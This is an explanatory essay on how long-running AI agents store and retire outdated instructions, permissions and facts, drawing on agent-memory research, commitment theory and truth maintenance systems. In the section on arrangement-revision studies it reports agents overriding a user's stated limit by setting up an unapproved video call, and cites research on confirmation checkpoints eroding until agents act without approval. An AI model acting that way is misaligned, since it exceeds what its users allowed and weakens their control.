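# How long-running AI agents should retire outdated instructions, permissions and facts

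## What an agent remembers and how a record goes out of date

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task. The model reads a description of the situation, picks an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and picks the next action. Some agents now stay on one job for weeks. They collect notes on what people told them to do, what they may do without asking, and what they found out. Some of these notes stop being valid while the agent still holds them, for example when a manager changes her mind about a rule or the colleague who gave a permission leaves the company.

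An agent retires a note when it stops treating it as something to act on, whether or not the text stays on file. Two bodies of theory, both developed well before language models, are relevant to when an agent should do this. Truth maintenance tracks the reasons behind each belief, and belief revision concerns what to give up when beliefs conflict. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured what language-model agents do with withdrawn rules, lapsed permissions and old facts.

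### From one session to the next

The language model inside an agent keeps nothing between calls. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that seems to remember that its user is vegetarian because other software saved a line about the user's diet and pastes it into every new conversation. Each call has to include all the information the model needs about the current job, and that information has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at one time.

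Programmers call the software around the model the scaffold. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven of them run mainly on one cycle, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and gets an observation back. Every turn of the cycle adds text, so the history grows until it no longer fits in the model's context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary. Rombaut counted seven strategies for keeping the history short, some of which summarise old turns while others just cut them off, and found no sign that developers are converging on one. The choice matters because a rule that a user typed on the first morning sits in the oldest part of the conversation, which compaction usually shortens first.

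Compaction keeps one conversation going. To carry something into a new conversation, or session, the agent needs a memory store, a set of notes kept outside the model, often in plain text files, that it can read later. Each item in the store is called a record. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments with such stores on the company's Claude models. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary of that work, describes four layers. The bottom layer is the transcripts, raw logs of what users asked and what the agent did and saw. The second layer holds notes the agent chose to write. The third holds pages that gather what the agent knows on a topic and link to other notes, like a wiki. The top layer is a short text that the scaffold puts into the context window at the start of each session, before the agent has searched for anything.

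A note has no effect until it is brought back into the context window, and agents can skip this step, called retrieval. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent answered a series of questions by querying a database. Each question began a fresh session in which only a folder of notes survived from earlier ones. After each answer, the agent learned the correct one and could write a note for next time. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sonnet 4.6 opened its notes before answering less than half of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 5, did so nine times in ten. Adding a prompt that asked Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses explicitly almost doubled its score.

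The notes also differed. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked. Most entries by Opus 5 recorded both a rule and how the agent knew it was right. Without those grounds, a later reader deciding whether to retire the rule would have nothing to re-examine.

Developers also write notes for the agent, in instruction files that they leave in the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for an instruction file named CLAUDE.md. Rombaut's example of a line in it is "always run tests before committing". Claude Code also keeps its own notes, indexed in a file named MEMORY.md, and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file into each session. The limit is useful because text at the top of the hierarchy uses up the context window, and a wrong line there goes into every session. According to Claude Code's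 documentation, models also follow long instruction files less faithfully than short ones.

### More notes, more of them out of date

Anthropic had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which badges mark progress, and gave each a folder it could read and write. 机器之心 compares two of the folders after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, an old model, had won one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders, with a separate file for each battle, item and character it encountered. Fable 5, a much newer model, had won four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file with its current goals and its own rules for using the notes.

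Anthropic's explanation is that the game kept changing, so the detailed notes kept going out of date and the agent spent more and more of its effort on them instead of the game. At around step 10,000, Sonnet 3.7 started its fourth set of "master" folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 left out whatever the screen would show it anyway, such as its money and its position on the map. It wrote down plans, strategies and rules it had tested, which would otherwise have been lost at the end of the session.

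A stronger model plays better and also takes better notes, so the badge counts do not measure how much the notes contributed. A smaller test in the same game comes closer to measuring this. The agent had to get through Mount Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. It used a nearby building as a landmark but wrote down that the building was on the east side, when it was on the west. After leaving the building, the agent concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked it as done, then fell down a one-way slope back to the road it had come by. In keeping with the note, it concluded that it had walked too far west. On the run with the wrong note, it fell back to the road three times and never reached the next city.

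The researchers then ran what Anthropic calls dreaming on the same folder. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced this scheduled process in May. It reviews past sessions and the memory store, then rewrites the notes. Claude checked the notes against the transcripts and corrected the error. With the corrected note, the agent walked back to the mountain and got through to the city.

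This is one case, and the note about the building was not strictly stale, because it had been false from the start. A stale record is one that no longer holds but that the agent still treats as current. Rereading a session's transcript can show that a note is wrong about what happened, but not that somebody changed a rule after the session ended. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a product page, describes a log that lets developers see which agent and session produced each memory. The log establishes a memory's provenance, or where it came from, but even a memory from a reliable source can be out of date.

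### What researchers have studied

Unlike an agent playing *Pokémon Red*, an agent at work may also hold approvals that someone can revoke, as well as passwords and half-finished commitments. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this wider class of systems. It defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on what it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. An agent that runs once a day counts if it acts on yesterday's notes, but one that runs continuously doesn't count if it erases everything between requests.

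The survey labeled each of 435 works by the stages of a record's life and the properties of a record that it addresses. A work can have several labels.

| What the work deals with | Works out of 435 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving records | 269 | 62% |
| Writing records | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 | 20% |
| Authority: what permits a record to influence an action | 72 | 17% |
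| Forgetting records | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back decisions that rested on them | 27 | 6% |

Authority was the rarest of the six properties coded, and none of the 435 works reported how often an agent recovers after its store becomes corrupt, or what resources recovery took. Ding and colleagues call the counts scoping estimates, not a census. They deliberately searched for work on authority, deletion and rollback, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from neglecting those topics in the search. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since a second coder working blind on 236 of the works reached an agreement of 0.74 on the properties. The share of works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback has risen quickly, from 12% in 2023 to 46% in the incomplete year 2026.

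Authority is the property that matters most when a record may no longer apply. According to the survey, a system can correctly retrieve a user's stored preference and still go wrong if the user has since withdrawn it. The usual recall tests would count that retrieval as a success.

### Five kinds of record

How a record ends depends on what sort of record it is.

| Kind | Example | What can end it |
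|---|---|---|
| Fact | The test server runs version 3 | The world changes |
| Goal | Move all customers to the new database | Someone achieves it, it becomes impossible, or the person who set it gives it up |
| Instruction | Send the sales figures every Monday | The issuer withdraws it, a later instruction supersedes it, or it lapses |
| Constraint | Do not email customers during the audit | The issuer lifts it, or the period or condition attached to it ends |
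| Permission | You may spend up to €200 without asking | The issuer revokes it, its term runs out, or the agent uses it up |

The issuer is the person or body whose authority makes an instruction or permission valid. An issuer withdraws an instruction by explicitly cancelling it. Cancelling a permission is usually called revoking it. A later instruction supersedes an earlier one by replacing it on the same matter. An instruction lapses when it ends without anyone cancelling it, because a deadline has passed, the task is complete, or the reason for it no longer applies.

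Facts differ from the other kinds of record in the table because their truth doesn't depend on what anyone says. An agent that doubts a fact can often check it directly, for example by looking up which version the test server runs. For the other kinds, checking the world is not enough, because they depend on what someone with the authority to decide has said or would say now. Constraints and permissions also differ from instructions because they don't give the agent anything to do. A constraint rules out an action, while a permission allows an action that the agent would otherwise have to ask about and may never take.

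A single sentence can mix these kinds of record. "Don't touch the billing code until Maria is back" is a constraint that depends on a fact, and it ends when Maria returns. "Don't touch the billing code, Maria is away" is harder to interpret because it gives a reason for the constraint but doesn't say when it ends, so it isn't obvious that Maria's return lifts it.

Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes what happens when nobody looks into such a case. He had told the program that collects new papers for him to bring only peer-reviewed work. Then much of the useful material in his field, AI and education, began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies. For months the program excluded that material because of one line near the top of a memory file. He got no error message, because the only symptom of such a rule is missing material.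 Colleagues kept emailing him papers that the program should have found first, and eventually he read the file. The program had been following a rule he never withdrew. It is debatable whether it should have done anything else, since few people would want an assistant that drops a rule whenever it judges the reason to be gone.

### Two opposite errors

An agent can act on a record that has ended, or it can drop a record that still binds.

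Acting on an ended record is the easier error to find examples of. Bronsdon writes that two weeks after he gave his agent a persistent memory, it told him a vendor's approval was still pending, though he had cleared it a week earlier. Ding and colleagues mention a stored credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to expire. Outdated records can be worse than none. Bronsdon cites a test in which the facts behind the agent's notes later reversed. An agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21, one with no memory scored 0.31, and one that retired its stale notes scored 0.95. Full reversal is an extreme condition, though. Most stores hold a mixture of current and outdated records, and wiping everything from them would be a poor policy.

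Agents often drop live records by accident while tidying or condensing their notes. In one of Anthropic's tasks, which simulated the purchase of a company, Claude had to write a brief from a set of contracts, and graders checked whether it got the contract terms right. Several agents took notes at the same time in one shared table of terms, overwriting one another's entries and leaving out clauses that no one had decided to retire. The resulting brief covered 41 of the 57 facts on the marking list. Coverage went up when each contract got its own page, written by a single agent and quoting the terms exactly. Constraints can erode in a similar way. Ding and colleagues point to research on how routine interactions gradually weaken the points at which an agent stops to ask for confirmation, until it does things that no one approved.

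An agent can wrongly keep a record or wrongly drop one, and any policy that makes one error rarer tends to make the other more common. Which error does more harm depends on the kind of record. An agent that wrongly keeps a permission may do something that nobody now allows, while one that wrongly drops a permission asks an unnecessary question. The reverse holds for constraints, because dropping a prohibition that still applies can cause the damage it was meant to prevent, while keeping an outdated one mostly results in lost work. Illingworth's missing papers suggest, though, that this loss can go unnoticed for a long time. So no single default, whether to keep or to forget when in doubt, can be right for the whole store.

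### The release agent

The following invented example, which spans 26 days, combines these difficulties. A software company has a release agent that publishes new versions of its program and deploys them (installs them on the company's servers).

- **Day 1.** The owner of the project tells the agent to publish every Friday.
- **Day 3.** The owner forbids deploying to the EU server, because its backup is broken.
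- **Day 5.** The owner lets Ana, a colleague, authorise deployments. Ana lets the agent deploy without asking.
- **Day 12.** The agent notes that version 4 passed its security check.
- **Day 20.** A technician mentions that someone has repaired the backup.
- **Day 22.** A public security advisory withdraws a library, a piece of ready-made code, that version 4 uses.
- **Day 25.** Ana leaves the company.
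- **Day 26.** The owner says "deploy to every server".

By day 26, the last day, the store holds an instruction from day 1, a constraint from day 3, a permission from day 5 that came through Ana, and a fact from day 12. Nobody has explicitly cancelled any of them. If the agent follows only the newest message, it installs version 4 on every server, including the EU one. If it follows every stored record, it stays off the EU server, relies on Ana's permission for the others, and treats the security check as still valid. The technician knew about the backup but had not issued the ban. The owner had issued it, but it is unclear whether he was thinking of the EU server when he said "every". The agent has to work out which of the four records still apply.

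## What ends a goal or a standing instruction

The release agent's four records all involve the same problem of when an agent may drop a commitment. Philosophers and AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models, and most of them started from the view that an agent shouldn't drop a commitment without good reason.

The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes wanting to play basketball this afternoon from intending to, in a passage that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote in their lecture slides. If he only wants to play, he still has to weigh that desire against his others before he decides what to do. Once he intends to play, "the matter is settled", and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

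This stability saves thought, which any agent with limited time needs to do in a world that changes quickly. It also lets later decisions build on earlier ones. An agent that intends to publish on Friday can rule out a risky change on Thursday night, and its colleagues can promise customers a Friday release. An agent that reopened the question every morning would lose these benefits, and a language model may well reach different answers on different mornings.

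A plan that resists reconsideration can outlive its purpose, so a theory of commitment has to list the conditions under which a commitment ends.

### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define how committed an agent is to a goal by the conditions under which it can drop the goal. They call the result a persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the definition with a small change:

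```
PGOAL(x, p, q)  =  BEL(x, ¬p)
                 ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)
                 ∧ UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q),  GOAL(x, ◇p) )
```

Here x is the agent, p is what it wants to bring about, and q is its reason. BEL means the agent believes something, and GOAL means it wants something. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". ◇p means p is true at some point from now on, and □¬p means p will never be true. UNTIL(A, B) means B stays true until A becomes true.

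In words, the agent believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps this goal until it believes that p has come true, that p never will, or that q, the reason for the goal, no longer holds. Without q, the agent gives up the goal only when it believes p has been achieved or is impossible, and Levesque and colleagues call such an agent "fanatically" committed.

Two details of the definition matter for agents with a memory store. First, the exits depend on what the agent believes, even if the belief is false. When a wrong note led the agent playing *Pokémon Red* to mark Mount Moon as done, it dropped a goal it hadn't achieved, as the definition prescribes. Second, under the reason clause, an agent that believes q is false may drop the goal but doesn't have to.

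### Applying it to "publish every Friday"

The definition fits a single task well. If an upload fails on Friday morning, the agent still believes the release is possible and hasn't happened, so it keeps the goal and tries again.

A standing instruction, such as to release a new version every Friday, is harder to fit. If p is "a new version is out", the first release makes p true and the agent is finished, which is not what the owner meant. If p is "a new version comes out every Friday", the agent can never believe that it has succeeded, because there is always another Friday. Worse, a single missed Friday makes p false for good, so the agent would have to abandon the whole instruction over one late release, which the owner didn't mean either.

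Munindar Singh found a related fault in the original theory. In that theory, an agent with a persistent goal must believe that the goal is not yet met. An agent that has just done something can't believe that it hasn't done it, so it can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) aims to repair this fault by attaching an expected outcome to each action. A lumberjack who swings the axe again intends a deeper cut, which the previous swing did not achieve.

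The same repair works for the release agent. Each week the instruction produces a new goal, "a new version comes out this Friday", and q is "the owner still wants Friday releases". That week's goal ends when the agent publishes or misses the day, but the instruction stays in force. If the owner withdraws the instruction, q becomes false and the agent is no longer committed to any further Friday releases.

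### The ways an instruction can end

| What ends it | Example | What the agent has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Its term | Publish every Friday until 31 March | The calendar |
| Its task | Publish the fix for Monday's outage | Whether the fix is out |
| Its condition | Stay off the EU server while its backup is broken | The backup |
| Its reason | Stay off the EU server, because its backup is broken | The backup, and whether the owner had other reasons |
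| Its issuer's word | Stop the Friday releases | Whether the message comes from the owner |

The formal definition has a clause for completed tasks, but every other case in the table has to go into q. Levesque and colleagues mention that q can even include an expiry date. Relying on q makes the definition flexible but leaves the hardest decision to whoever fills it in.

An instruction can also pause without ending. If the company freezes all releases for two weeks, the Friday instruction conflicts with the freeze but should resume afterwards. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. Khan and Lespérance, in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, make such a goal inactive instead of dropping it permanently. This seems clearly better for standing instructions, since otherwise the owner would have to repeat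 them after every interruption.

### Does an order end when its reason does?

The owner banned the EU server, giving the broken backup as the reason, but set no end date or condition for lifting the ban. On day 20 the agent heard that the backup worked again.

One answer is that the ban ends on day 20. Creel (2005), in a thesis also titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives the general principle that an agent should keep an unachieved intention until it believes the intention impossible or "the original reason for the intention is gone". In the formula, q is "the backup is broken". An agent built this way stops obeying a rule once the reason for it is gone, so the owner doesn't have to remember every ban he issued.

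The drawback is that people seldom state all their reasons. The owner may also have worried about European customers or a contract, and mentioned the backup because it was the most urgent problem that day. The agent could also be wrong about the repair. Anyone the agent trusts about backups can lift the owner's ban, perhaps without knowing it exists.

The opposite answer is that only the owner can end a goal or instruction. *Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005) models agents that adopt a goal on request and keep it until the same requester cancels it. Requesters can cancel only requests they have already made. After a cancellation, the agent has the goals it would have had without that request, and later requests still count. In this model, the technician's news changes what the agent knows about the backup but has no effect on the ban.

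This policy is predictable, and it protects the owner's unstated reasons. But it relies entirely on the owner's memory, and people forget. Illingworth's program followed the policy exactly, and he lost months of papers. The model of Shapiro and colleagues causes another problem on day 26. Their agent ignores any request that conflicts with a goal it already has. The owner's "deploy to every server" conflicts with his own earlier ban, so the agent would ignore the new order until he cancelled the ban. Shapiro and colleagues call this a simple way to handle conflicts and leave a better one to future work.

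A middle position comes from research on teamwork. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, A and B, where A leads the way until B knows the route home. If each intends to do his part but has no duty to signal the other, A may see B stop with engine trouble, conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. A shared goal needs a stricter rule. A driver who privately discovers that the goal has been reached, or can't be, stops pursuing it but becomes committed to letting the other know.

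Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* applies this to requests and extends it to reasons. A team member who finds that the condition behind a goal no longer holds may drop the goal, but must still tell the others what they found. In the paper's definition of a request, the agent's commitment depends on the requester's commitment, which depends on the requester's own reason. On a strict reading, repairing the backup removes the owner's reason for the ban but not the agent's. The agent observes the ban because the owner wants it, and an owner who hasn't heard about the repair presumably still does.

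This reading gives the best default for the release agent. The agent should stay off the EU server and tell the owner on day 20 that the backup works again. The owner can then lift the ban in one message or mention the contract. The agent's message interrupts him, and the method fails if he never replies. Levesque and colleagues assume that team members can always agree on where a goal stands. Waiting for the owner's answer is safer with a ban than with an instruction to keep spending money, so whether an agent should keep an instruction, verify it or ask about it depends on the stakes.

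The method also needs a reason on file, which Illingworth's one-line rule lacked. Truth maintenance systems store it with the record, as a justification.

### What agents do after a user changes an arrangement

All these theories assume that an agent registers a change once someone announces it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents do. In each of its 160 scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user agrees but in a later session tells the assistant to ask first instead. In another, the user agrees only within a limit, such as for invitations from friends in a painting class. Each scenario is part of a history of 18 sessions over two to five months, which ends with a new request that the arrangement might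 cover.

The agents often failed to act on the replacement. With the complete history, they acted correctly after a revision in 74% of cases, averaged over four language models. With four add-on memory systems instead of the full history, the figure fell to between 40% and 59%, which suggests that these systems lose or blur many revisions. The 26% failure rate with the full history is more troubling, because those agents had the user's later message in their context window. The models were small, fast ones (GPT-5.4-mini, for example), and stronger models may do better. A wrong action also doesn't always mean following the old arrangement, since an agent can fail by asking about something the user has already decided.

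Chen and colleagues then audited two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which manage their own memories. Hermes keeps files about the user and its own skills and reviews them after each session. OpenJarvis extracts facts from the conversation one turn at a time. In the table, the first figure is for the agent running on the Qwen model and the second is for the agent running on DeepSeek.

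| | Hermes | OpenJarvis |
|---|---|---|
| Old value still stored after a revision | 27% / 47% | 0% / 1% |
| New value stored after a revision | 69% / 38% | 78% / 79% |
| Limit preserved, among stored proposals that had one | 73% / 59% | 11% / 4% |
| Right action after a revision | 56% / 34% | 63% / 49% |

Hermes usually keeps the limits on an arrangement but often keeps the outdated version too. OpenJarvis almost never holds an outdated value, but it drops nearly all the limits. Chen and colleagues note that OpenJarvis has no explicit way to represent scope. That is a serious gap, because a limit can be what ends an instruction. If a memory store shortens "publish every Friday until 31 March" to "publishes on Fridays", the instruction will stay in force after 31 March.

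The bottom row shows that removing old values from an agent's memory does not ensure that it acts correctly. OpenJarvis on DeepSeek had the new value in 79% of cases and the old one in 1%, yet it acted correctly only about half the time. Many of these errors are probably needless questions, since this combination also asked for confirmation in 89% of the cases where the user had already agreed. Asking again is safer than following a cancelled arrangement, but a standing instruction is of little use to someone who has to confirm everything twice.

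Agents also ignored limits they could see. One user agreed to video for future calls "with Leah only". Three of the four models, given the full history, also set up a video call with his editor, Priya, without asking. DeepSeek mentioned the restriction while breaking it.

The audit also suggests a problem with the view that only the issuer can end an order. A user is unlikely to cancel an instruction he doesn't know the agent has attributed to him. In some histories, the user ignored the assistant's proposal and changed the subject. When Hermes or OpenJarvis stored such a proposal, it recorded the proposal as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases.

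Chen and colleagues' remedy is a separate ledger. Each entry lists who proposed an arrangement, its scope, the supporting dialogue, and whether it is confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. Across ten combinations of model and memory, the ledger and checks before consequential actions together raised the share of appropriate actions from 55–70% to 81–85%. None of the five statuses covers an arrangement that has expired, so an expiry date would have to go in the scope field.

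### A memory that only adds

Some designs have no place for an ending at all. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, wanted to stop chatbots from forgetting rules such as "begin all your responses with the letter r". Their system keeps standing instructions in a separate memory and puts all of them in front of the model at every turn. A small language model reads each user message and decides whether it contains such an instruction. The memory then changes as follows:

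```
M(t+1)  =  M(t) ∪ I(u(t+1))
```

M(t) is the set of instructions after turn t, and I(u(t+1)) is the user's next message if the small model classed it as an instruction, or the empty set if it didn't. The sign ∪ joins the two sets, which never removes anything, and Hong and colleagues describe no separate step for removing instructions. Even a fanatically committed agent drops a goal that it has achieved or believes to be impossible. An instruction in this memory stays there even if the agent has carried it out or believes it to be impossible, or if the user withdraws it.

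Suppose the user later writes "you can stop starting with r". If the small model classes this as an instruction, the system stores it in memory with the old rule, and the main model gets both at every turn and has to work out which applies. If not, the message goes into the ordinary conversation history. The system includes an old exchange from that history only when it is similar enough to the current question. A question about pottery won't bring back a remark about the letter r, so the main model would get the old rule at every turn but the cancellation only occasionally.

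The design solves the problem it was built for. Without the separate memory, the score for following an early rule fell from 8.18 to 1.95. But the test gives higher scores for keeping rules, so it can't measure the harm of never dropping one.

Messages can also enter this memory by mistake. In a test on 418 messages, the small model caught 34 of the 38 real standing instructions and wrongly admitted 21 other messages. If a request for one 200-word summary is wrongly admitted, it stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation. Hong and colleagues found that a single stray entry did little harm, with a score of about 7.7, but such entries would accumulate over weeks of use.

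## Recording the reasons for each record: truth maintenance

The instruction memory of Hong and colleagues stores a rule without the reason for it, so no later event can count against the rule. A truth maintenance system is a program that also stores the reasons and, after every change, works out which items in a database still have a good enough reason.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a separate problem solver that draws all conclusions and reports each one to the truth maintenance system, along with the items used to reach it. In an AI agent, the language model would be the problem solver, and the truth maintenance system would be part of the scaffold, next to the memory store.

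Jon Doyle published an influential system of this kind in 1979 and restated it in exact terms in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983). By then he preferred the name "reason maintenance" to "truth maintenance" as less deceptive, since the program keeps track of reasons and cannot determine what is true.

### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's system represents each item as a node. A node is in when it currently has a valid justification and out when it has none. An item that is out isn't necessarily false. If nobody has reported on the backup, "the backup is broken" and "the backup works" are both out.

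The standard kind of justification, called a support-list justification, has an in-list A, an out-list B and a node c that it supports:

```
A \\ B ⊢ c      if every node in A is in and every node in B is out, then c is in
```

A node can have several justifications but needs only one to be valid. If both of a justification's lists are empty, it is always valid and the node is a premise.

The out-list makes the system useful for records that can end. "Publish every Friday" can have the owner's order on its in-list and "the owner withdrew it" on its out-list. The instruction then stands as long as the store holds no withdrawal, so the agent doesn't have to prove that the owner hasn't changed his mind, which it could never do. But a withdrawal has no effect if it never reaches the store.

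Doyle did not intend the system only for beliefs. He writes that nodes usually stand for beliefs, desires, rules or procedures, and that the idea applies to "all sorts of mental structures". The program never looks at what a node means, so the same two lists can support a fact, an intention, a ban or a permission. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, for example, translates almost directly:

```
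{reason q} \\ {p achieved, p impossible} ⊢ pursue p
```

The translation is a little stricter than the original, which lets the agent keep a goal after the reason for it has gone. In the translation, the goal goes out automatically as soon as q loses its support, even if nobody has shown q to be false.

Justifications must not run in a circle. Suppose the agent copies "the backup is broken" from a technician's report into its server notes, then from there into a weekly summary, and later cites the summary as evidence for the server notes. If the technician withdraws the report, the two notes still justify each other. Doyle prevents this by requiring well-founded support: a finite chain of valid justifications that starts from what the problem solver supplied and uses only nodes the chain has already reached. Neither note has such a chain, so the agent stops believing both. An agent that keeps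 summarising its own notes could easily produce loops like this.

When a node changes, the program rechecks every justification that mentions it, then does the same for each node whose status changes as a result. Stuart Shapiro's *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (1998) gives the stopping rule that if a node has another justification, it keeps its status and the program goes no further from there. This rule needs care when nodes support each other, as the two notes about the backup do, because each could keep its status on the strength of the other. A safe program first removes everything that depends on the change, then restores only what it can justify again starting from nodes outside that group. De Kleer complained that few of the systems that let a user remove a justification did so correctly, which would mean leaving every label as if that justification had never existed.

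### The ban on the EU server, encoded twice

There are two natural ways to record the owner's ban of day 3. The first makes the ban depend on the backup:

```
{owner ordered it, backup is broken} \\ {owner withdrew it} ⊢ stay off the EU server
```

The second leaves the backup out:

```
{owner ordered it} \\ {owner withdrew it} ⊢ stay off the EU server
```

In both cases the state of the backup has justifications of its own:

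```
{failure report, day 3}        \\ {backup works again}   ⊢ backup is broken
{technician's message, day 20} \\ {backup failed again}  ⊢ backup works again
```

When the technician's message arrives on day 20, "backup works again" is labelled in. Because that node is on the out-list of "backup is broken", "backup is broken" is labelled out. Under the first encoding, the ban loses its only valid justification and is labelled out too. Under the second, the ban stays in force because none of its justifications mentions the backup.

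Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the backup fails again on day 24. "Backup failed again" comes in, and the change spreads back along the same links.

| Node | Day 3 | Day 20 | After a second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner ordered the ban | in | in | in |
| Owner withdrew the ban | out | out | out |
| Backup works again | out | in | out |
| Backup is broken | in | out | in |
| Stay off the EU server (first encoding) | in | out | in |
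| Stay off the EU server (second encoding) | in | in | in |

Under the first encoding, the ban returns without the owner having to reissue it. The agent retired the ban by reasoned retraction, which means it added a reason against one of the ban's supports and kept the ban and its justification in the store. The retirement lasts only as long as that reason holds. If the agent had instead deleted the line about the EU server on day 20, it would be free on day 24 to deploy to a server without a working backup.

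The encodings correspond to the two opposite answers to whether an order ends when its reason does, and nothing in truth maintenance favours either one. The compromise from research on teamwork, in which the agent keeps the ban but reports the repair, takes one more justification on top of the second encoding:

```
{stay off the EU server, backup works again} \\ {owner knows of the repair}
      ⊢ tell the owner about the repair
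```

The node it supports is a goal, which comes in on day 20 and goes out when the owner has heard the news or withdraws the ban, or when the backup fails again.

### Tracing a conflict to its sources

On day 26 the owner says "deploy to every server". Under the first encoding there is no conflict, since the ban is already out. Under the second, the agent now has both "stay off the EU server" and "deploy to the EU server". The problem solver can record that the two together support a contradiction, a special node that must never be in, so one of them has to be made out.

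The crude method is chronological backtracking, which undoes the latest entries first. Stuart Shapiro describes a database with 100 entries in which adding the 101st reveals a contradiction. The program removes entry 100 and tries again, then entry 99, and so on until the contradiction disappears. If the release agent did this, it would start by removing the records that Ana had left the company and that the security advisory had come out.

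Dependency-directed backtracking follows the justifications back from a contradiction to find only the entries that contributed to it. The program also stores the conflicting combination so that it won't try it again. De Kleer illustrates the benefit with a small puzzle that has three two-way choices and some slow arithmetic. Trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. A program could easily avoid eight of those 14 by keeping track of dependencies.

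Tracing the conflict yields a list of suspects but doesn't identify the culprit. In de Kleer's sketch of Doyle's procedure, the suspects are the nodes that are in only because something else is out. The program picks one and brings in a node from its out-list. If it picks the ban, it adds this:

```
{owner ordered it, deploy to the EU server} \\ {} ⊢ owner withdrew it
```

The agent has now concluded that the owner withdrew the ban, only because his orders conflict. Perhaps he did mean to withdraw it. But the program could just as easily have chosen to retract the new order, and concluded that the owner had cancelled it moments after giving it.

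Stuart Shapiro calls deciding which entry is at fault "much less clear" than finding the entries that might be. SNeBR, a system he helped design, shows those entries to the user and lets the user choose. SNePSwD, a related system, accepts a ranking of entries by importance, an idea that work on belief revision develops into general rules. When a single message can settle the matter, as on day 26, it is hard to do better than asking.

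### Every set of assumptions at once

Suppose the company's legal department has also banned deployments to the EU server, for separate reasons. The constraint then has two justifications. In Doyle's system, the repair invalidates one of them, but the other keeps the node "in". Someone still has to trace back through the links to see what the ban now rests on. The program also has to change the legal department's node and relabel to show what would happen if the department lifted its ban.

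De Kleer's assumption-based system avoids both steps by doing the work in advance. Its nodes don't have a single status. Each one carries a label listing the sets of assumptions from which it follows. For the EU server, under the first encoding, the label is

```
stay off the EU server:   { {order, broken}, {legal} }
```

where "order" is the assumption that the owner's order stands, "broken" that the backup is broken, and "legal" that the legal department's ban stands. A set of assumptions is an environment. If a contradiction follows from an environment, de Kleer calls it a nogood. Forbus and de Kleer (1993), in *Building Problem Solvers*, require a node's label to have four properties:

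- **Soundness:** the node follows from every environment in the label.
- **Consistency:** no environment in the label is a nogood.
- **Completeness:** every consistent environment from which the node follows contains one that is in the label.
- **Minimality:** no environment in the label contains another.

To find out whether the ban holds, the agent lists its current assumptions. If the list isn't a nogood, the agent checks whether the list contains all the assumptions in at least one of the label's environments.

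| What the agent assumes | Environment it contains | EU server |
|---|---|---|
| order, broken, legal | both | forbidden |
| order, legal (after the repair) | {legal} | forbidden |
| order (the legal department also gives way) | neither | allowed |
| order, broken (then the backup fails again) | {order, broken} | forbidden |

The label is the same in all four rows. The repair changes only the set the agent asks about, so nothing needs relabelling.

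To label a node that follows from two others, the program merges each environment in one node's label with each environment in the other's. It then deletes nogoods and any environment that contains a smaller one in the list. On day 26, after the owner's new order, "deploy to the EU server" has the label {{every}}. Combining it with the ban's label gives two nogoods, {order, broken, every} and {legal, every}. After the repair, the first no longer affects what the agent assumes, but the second still does. The new order therefore conflicts with the legal department's ban but no longer with the owner's, so the agent knows whom to ask.

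Deploying to the other servers depends only on "every", so the conflict doesn't change that label. De Kleer criticised earlier systems for avoiding contradictions so zealously that they abandoned one whole side of a conflict, including conclusions unrelated to it. If a release agent resolved this conflict by dropping the whole order of day 26, the American servers would not get their update.

De Kleer's basic system has no out-lists. To make a justification cancellable, a user adds an extra assumption to it, such as "the order stands", and later cancels the justification by declaring that assumption contradictory. Undoing such a declaration can affect every label in the database, so the method suits an order that the owner has cancelled for good. For a backup that may fail again, it is better to leave "broken" out of the current set of assumptions and put it back when necessary.

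### What the labels cost

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments. A label lists only the minimal ones, which excludes most of them, but the number left can still grow exponentially. If a release needs ten approvals and either of two managers can give each one, there are 20 assumptions, and the label of "release approved" contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. With thirty approvals, it contains more than a billion.

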